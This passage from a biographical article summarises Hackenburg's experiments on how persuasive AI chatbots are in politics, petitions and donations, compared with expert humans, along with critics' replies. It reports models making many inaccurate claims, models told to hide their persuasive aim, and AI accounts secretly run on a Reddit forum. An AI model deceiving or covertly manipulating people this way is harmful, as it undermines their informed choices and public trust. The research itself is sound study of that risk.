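The researchers also estimated what someone could achieve by combining the most effective methods. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the highest predicted persuasiveness, then measured their actual effect. The average was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for all conversations, and 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed. In these 500 conversations, the AI models made an average of 22.5 claims per conversation, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

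### Reactions from other researchers

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study published in *Nature* on the same day, tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. Rand was a senior author, but Hackenburg was not an author. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters almost four points towards him, and comparable shifts in Canada and Poland were around ten points. Here too, chatbots that used evidence were more persuasive. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo praised both studies but noted that Hackenburg's *Science* paper used only UK participants, an objection that the *Nature* study partly answers by covering three other countries.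 He also pointed out that the participants were paid volunteers who had given informed consent, unlike voters in a real campaign.

Ethan Porter of George Washington University, in *Scientific American*'s *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, called the two papers "milestones in the literature" because they show that people do not simply reject facts that conflict with their beliefs. The philosopher Adina Roskies also found this encouraging, but added that people respond to apparent facts that are wrong, too. In the *Nature* study, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* (Argyle, 2025), a commentary in *Science*, describes politically biased but persuasive fabrications as a fundamental threat to democratic legitimacy.

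Researchers also disagree about what the effects would be outside an experiment. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argued that they would probably be larger, since people encounter AI continually and may trust it more when it is built into familiar products. Hackenburg and colleagues emphasise that few people may choose to have a long, fact-filled political argument with a chatbot. Both could be right if persuasion occurs in conversations about other subjects. Jacob Teeny, who had criticised Hackenburg's microtargeting study in 2024, gave Science News the example of someone asking about dinner and learning that the dish is a politician's favourite. The experiments do not settle this disagreement, because every participant in the treated groups had a conversation about politics.

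### Democracy and political knowledge

Hackenburg also worked with Summerfield on two papers about the wider political effects of AI. One, *The impact of advanced AI systems on democracy*, is a review by a large group of researchers led by Summerfield, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. It covers how AI might affect the conduct of elections, the principles behind democratic government and citizens' ability to make informed choices. It describes dangers, including persuasion and misinformation, as well as ways AI could inform citizens and help them find common ground.

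Lennart Luettgau of AISI led the other paper, which reports randomised experiments in which people researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the web. Political knowledge improved about equally in both groups. The paper also partly answers Hackenburg's 2024 question about how many citizens would turn to chatbots for political advice. In a survey of the UK public, about 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before the 2024 general election to look for information relevant to their vote.

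## Persuading people to act and competing with expert humans, 2026

Until 2026, Hackenburg's published persuasion experiments measured only people's stated opinions. Someone who moves from 50 to 60 on an agreement scale may still not sign a petition, donate or vote differently. Hackenburg's two main studies of 2026 tested whether AI can get people to act and whether it is more persuasive than unusually skilled human persuaders.

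### Petitions and donations

The first study, *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026), reports two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, one in September 2025 and the other in March 2026. Each experiment used eight real petitions from organisations such as the Electoral Reform Society, Liberty and the Woodland Trust, and randomly assigned one to each participant.

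The researchers told the AI models to persuade participants to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations averaged about five turns and seven minutes. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and press a button. Anyone who quit partway counted as not having signed.

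In the first experiment, the conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used some newer models and different prompts, the increase was 19.7 points. The effects on money were smaller. Participants in the first experiment gave an extra 4.9% of their study bonus, or about 8 pence, to the organisation behind the petition. Those in the second were 6.1 points more likely to direct a 25-pence donation to it. The conversations also made people work slightly harder at a tedious clicking task that raised money, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

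The control group's AI never mentioned the petition, so the 19.7 points combine the effect of the arguments with the effect of being asked. A third group, whose AI only asked for a signature, would have separated the two effects.

### Why attitudes did not predict actions

The study also measured how far each conversation changed people's support for the petition. Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes more also collected more signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasion strategies in the second.

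These correlations are very imprecise because there are so few points to compare. By the usual formula, the plausible range is roughly −0.5 to 0.5 for the first experiment and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone unnoticed.

The results for particular strategies are better evidence. One prompt had the model supply facts and evidence about the issue, the approach that had worked best in the *Science* study of conversation. In the first experiment, it raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for a varied set of other prompts, but produced no more signatures. In the second experiment, it was again the best strategy for changing attitudes, or one of the best (the paper describes it both ways), but the worst for getting signatures, at 16.2 points.

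The other strategies came from research on what makes people act. "Implementation intentions", which added 21.2 points, had the person plan when, where and how they would act. "Commitment escalation" (20.6 points) led them from shared values through stated intentions to an explicit pledge. The most effective prompt, at 23.7 points, described all the strategies and let the model choose among them. The gap between the best and worst prompts was only 7.5 points, perhaps partly because every version of the AI pressed for a signature.

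An exploratory analysis suggests why facts mattered less here. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, whereas signing rose mainly among people who did. Evidence about facial recognition may win over someone who had no objection to it, but someone who already objects only needs a reason to act now.

This limits what Hackenburg's earlier experiments can show. They ranked prompts, model sizes, training methods and kinds of personalisation by their effect on attitudes, and at least one of those rankings did not hold for signatures. The earlier measurements of opinion still stand, but the most persuasive model in the *Science* study may not be the best at getting people to donate or vote. The behaviours in the new study also required little of people, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that more demanding decisions, such as whether to get vaccinated, need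 separate tests.

Hackenburg and Luke Hewitt contributed equally to the study. They ran the experiments and analysed the data with Caroline Wagner of AISI, who became Hackenburg's closest collaborator on the next project.

### AI against expert humans

Earlier comparisons, including Hackenburg's own with eight political consultants, had not established how AI would perform against highly skilled and motivated people. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, first released in June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues report four preregistered experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. In 18,978 text conversations, either an AI or a human tried to persuade one of 6,923 people, who were not told which they were talking to.

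The first three experiments measured attitudes to ten UK policies, such as keeping the monarchy, allowing more immigration and legalising assisted suicide. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with the prompt to use facts and evidence. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic. These are the results for each group of human persuaders in the June version of the paper:

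| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | £30 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue about and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers worked for a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

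In each of the skilled groups, the four most persuasive people won prizes of £1,000, £750, £500 and £250. The debaters and selected laypeople also earned a bonus for each conversation, which grew with their persuasiveness relative to the AI and averaged £8 to £10.

No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for any one layperson or debater was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments. The AI led on all ten policies, by 3.0 to 9.6 points, and its lead was larger among people who initially favoured the position less.

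The set-up may have favoured the AI. Canvassers usually talk to people rather than type. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and human persuaders could not start typing until their partner had replied. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this may have slowed the persuaders compared with settings where they could paste in prepared answers. They also note that the AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders the audience knows and trusts. The paper's current version therefore concludes that AI was more persuasive "in text-based conversation" than the experts tested, which is a narrower claim than the title makes.

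### Speed, length and facts

In the second experiment, the researchers tried to close the gap from both sides. They gave 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have written at any point.

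After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 point, which chance could explain. In comparisons within the same experiment, the AI's lead over the debaters shrinks from 6.0 points to 4.1. The table's other leads, including the 4.6 points over the debaters before coaching, use the AI's average across three experiments, about 12.9 points. Against that average, the AI's lead over the coached debaters would be about 3.2 points.

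The researchers also created a constrained version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before replying and aimed for an average of 51 words. Before coaching, the debaters had taken about 95 seconds over each reply and written about 54 words, while the unconstrained AI wrote 294 words almost instantly.

The models did not follow the word limit reliably, so the researchers reset it every day with this formula:

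next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the desired average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. Keeping to that target for the remaining 60% would bring the overall average back to 51.

The constraint made the AI 4.2 points less persuasive and removed its lead over the coached debaters. The difference between the constrained AI and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

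Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the lead to information density. The constraint cut the AI's fact-checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. This is stronger evidence than the correlations in the *Science* study, because the researchers assigned the constraint at random.

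However, a short message also has less room for explanation, qualifications and replies to objections. The number of claims does not fully explain the tie either. The 54% increase amounted to 1.6 extra claims, which implies that the coached debaters made only four or five per conversation. The constrained AI made more than twice as many but was no more persuasive. Facts probably explain much of the AI's advantage over humans, but the debaters seem to have persuaded people more with each one.

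### The donation contest and the follow-up

The fourth experiment compared AI with 18 human canvassers at raising real donations. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked to either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Claude was prompted to explain what individual donations achieve, one of the strategies from the April study.

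In the current version of the paper, the AI raised donations by 21.3 points over the control group, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 points. Because the bonus was £1, the AI would bring in an extra £21.30 for every 100 people and the canvassers an extra £6.60, so the AI's effect was about 3.2 times as large.

The ratio between the AI's effect and the canvassers' is less certain than the AI's lead. The June version put the AI's effect at 17.2 points and the canvassers' at 6.4, a ratio of 2.7. But the margin of error on the canvassers' figure ran from about zero to 12.8, so the true ratio could be very large or well under two. The lead was estimated more precisely, at 10.8 points, with a range of 6.4 to 15.1.

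This experiment did not include a slowed-down AI. In the Falling Walls interview, Hackenburg calls limiting AI to human speed and length "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on", but the evidence for this limit comes from the experiments on attitudes. In the April study, giving facts about an issue was the least effective way to get signatures, so it is unclear whether a slower AI would also lose its lead in fundraising.

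In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up they had not preregistered. A median of ten months had passed since the first two experiments and about five since the others. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The humans' effects had also faded substantially, and Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect any effect on donations. In the *Science* study, more than a third of GPT-4o's effect had remained after one month. A single conversation shortly before a vote might therefore matter much more than the same conversation a year earlier. The researchers leave for future work the question of whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

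Hackenburg did more of the work on this study than on any since the master's dissertation. According to the author contributions, Hackenburg conceived the project, designed and ran all four experiments, recruited the debaters and canvassers, analysed the data, made the figures and wrote the first draft. Wagner helped with recruitment, running the experiments and drafting. Ed Saunders led the building of the platform, and Christopher Summerfield supervised. Co-author Hannah Rose Kirk, who like Hackenburg is at both Oxford and AISI, helped revise the paper.

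### Reach outside paid studies

Most critics of the expert study accept its results but doubt that they matter much outside it. Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, a saving that would help campaigns but not transform them.

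Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, offers some evidence from the US midterm elections of November 2026. He reports that when one campaign had chatbots text voters, only 1.7% replied. If everyone who replied had moved by 12.9 points, as in Hackenburg's experiments, the average shift among all voters contacted would have been about 0.2 points. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for most of the AI-generated advertising and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This argument is much weaker, because polls miss for many reasons and advertisements differ from conversations with a chatbot.

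Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, goes further and judges AI less persuasive overall than the typical professional. Linch defines persuasion broadly, to include building relationships and shaping mass opinion, and gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to experiments. Linch also considers the donation result overstated, because decisions about fractions of a pound may be a poor guide to decisions about larger gifts. But the article also describes contrary evidence from a Reddit forum for debating opinions, where AI accounts secretly run by researchers in Zurich changed more minds than about 98% of human users did. Nobody had paid the forum's users to pay attention, although they had already chosen to join a debate.

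Hackenburg and their co-authors had largely conceded the point about reach. In the April paper, they suggest that the main bottleneck may be getting people to engage at all, rather than finding the right technique. In the June paper, they write that great persuasive ability "does not imply limitless reach", and that conversations with a median length of 14 minutes would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

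The two sides differ more over where an audience might come from. Simon and Tadepalli mostly have in mind campaigns that must interrupt people to get their attention. Hackenburg points out in the Falling Walls interview that 900 million people already talk to a chatbot every week. The companies that run those chatbots do not have to win anyone's attention, and the June paper warns that they could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. It also describes a more hopeful possibility, in which cheap persuasion helps small charities and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents. The low reply rates of 2026 are good evidence against large effects from campaign chatbots so far, but they are little evidence of what a popular assistant could do if its developer, or someone else, made it persuasive.

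### Public views and current work

Hackenburg wants influence on people to become "a standard axis of AI evaluation", tested as rigorously as other capabilities. In the Falling Walls interview, they describe methods that governments and developers could apply before, during and after a model's release. They also argue that developers bear some responsibility for how persuasive their models are, because post-training and prompting, which developers choose, affect persuasiveness more than model size does. Hackenburg doesn't regard persuasive AI as harmful in itself, and cites the finding that chatbots can improve political knowledge as much as a web search does. They hope to study how AI affects decisions made by groups and organisations next.

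Hackenburg says in the interview that AI persuasion works through "informational density rather than psychological manipulation", which goes beyond the evidence. The claim describes the results on attitudes fairly well, but it does not fit the April study, in which escalating commitments and personal plans produced more signatures than facts about the issue did.

Hackenburg was an invited reviewer of the second International AI Safety Report, which also cites their research. The report is backed by more than 30 governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Hackenburg has presented their findings to UK policymakers and the intelligence community, and they publish data and code so that others can check the results. But for the expert study, AISI's rules allowed the release of only 24 example conversations, partly because transcripts labelled with their effects could be used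 to train more persuasive models.

Besides leading persuasion research at AISI, Hackenburg is a visiting fellow at the LSE's Data Science Institute, according to LSE's *The DSI Community*. They were a 2026 Falling Walls finalist in social sciences and humanities. Their Falling Walls profile describes their doctorate as still in progress and the expert study as a preprint under review at *Nature*.
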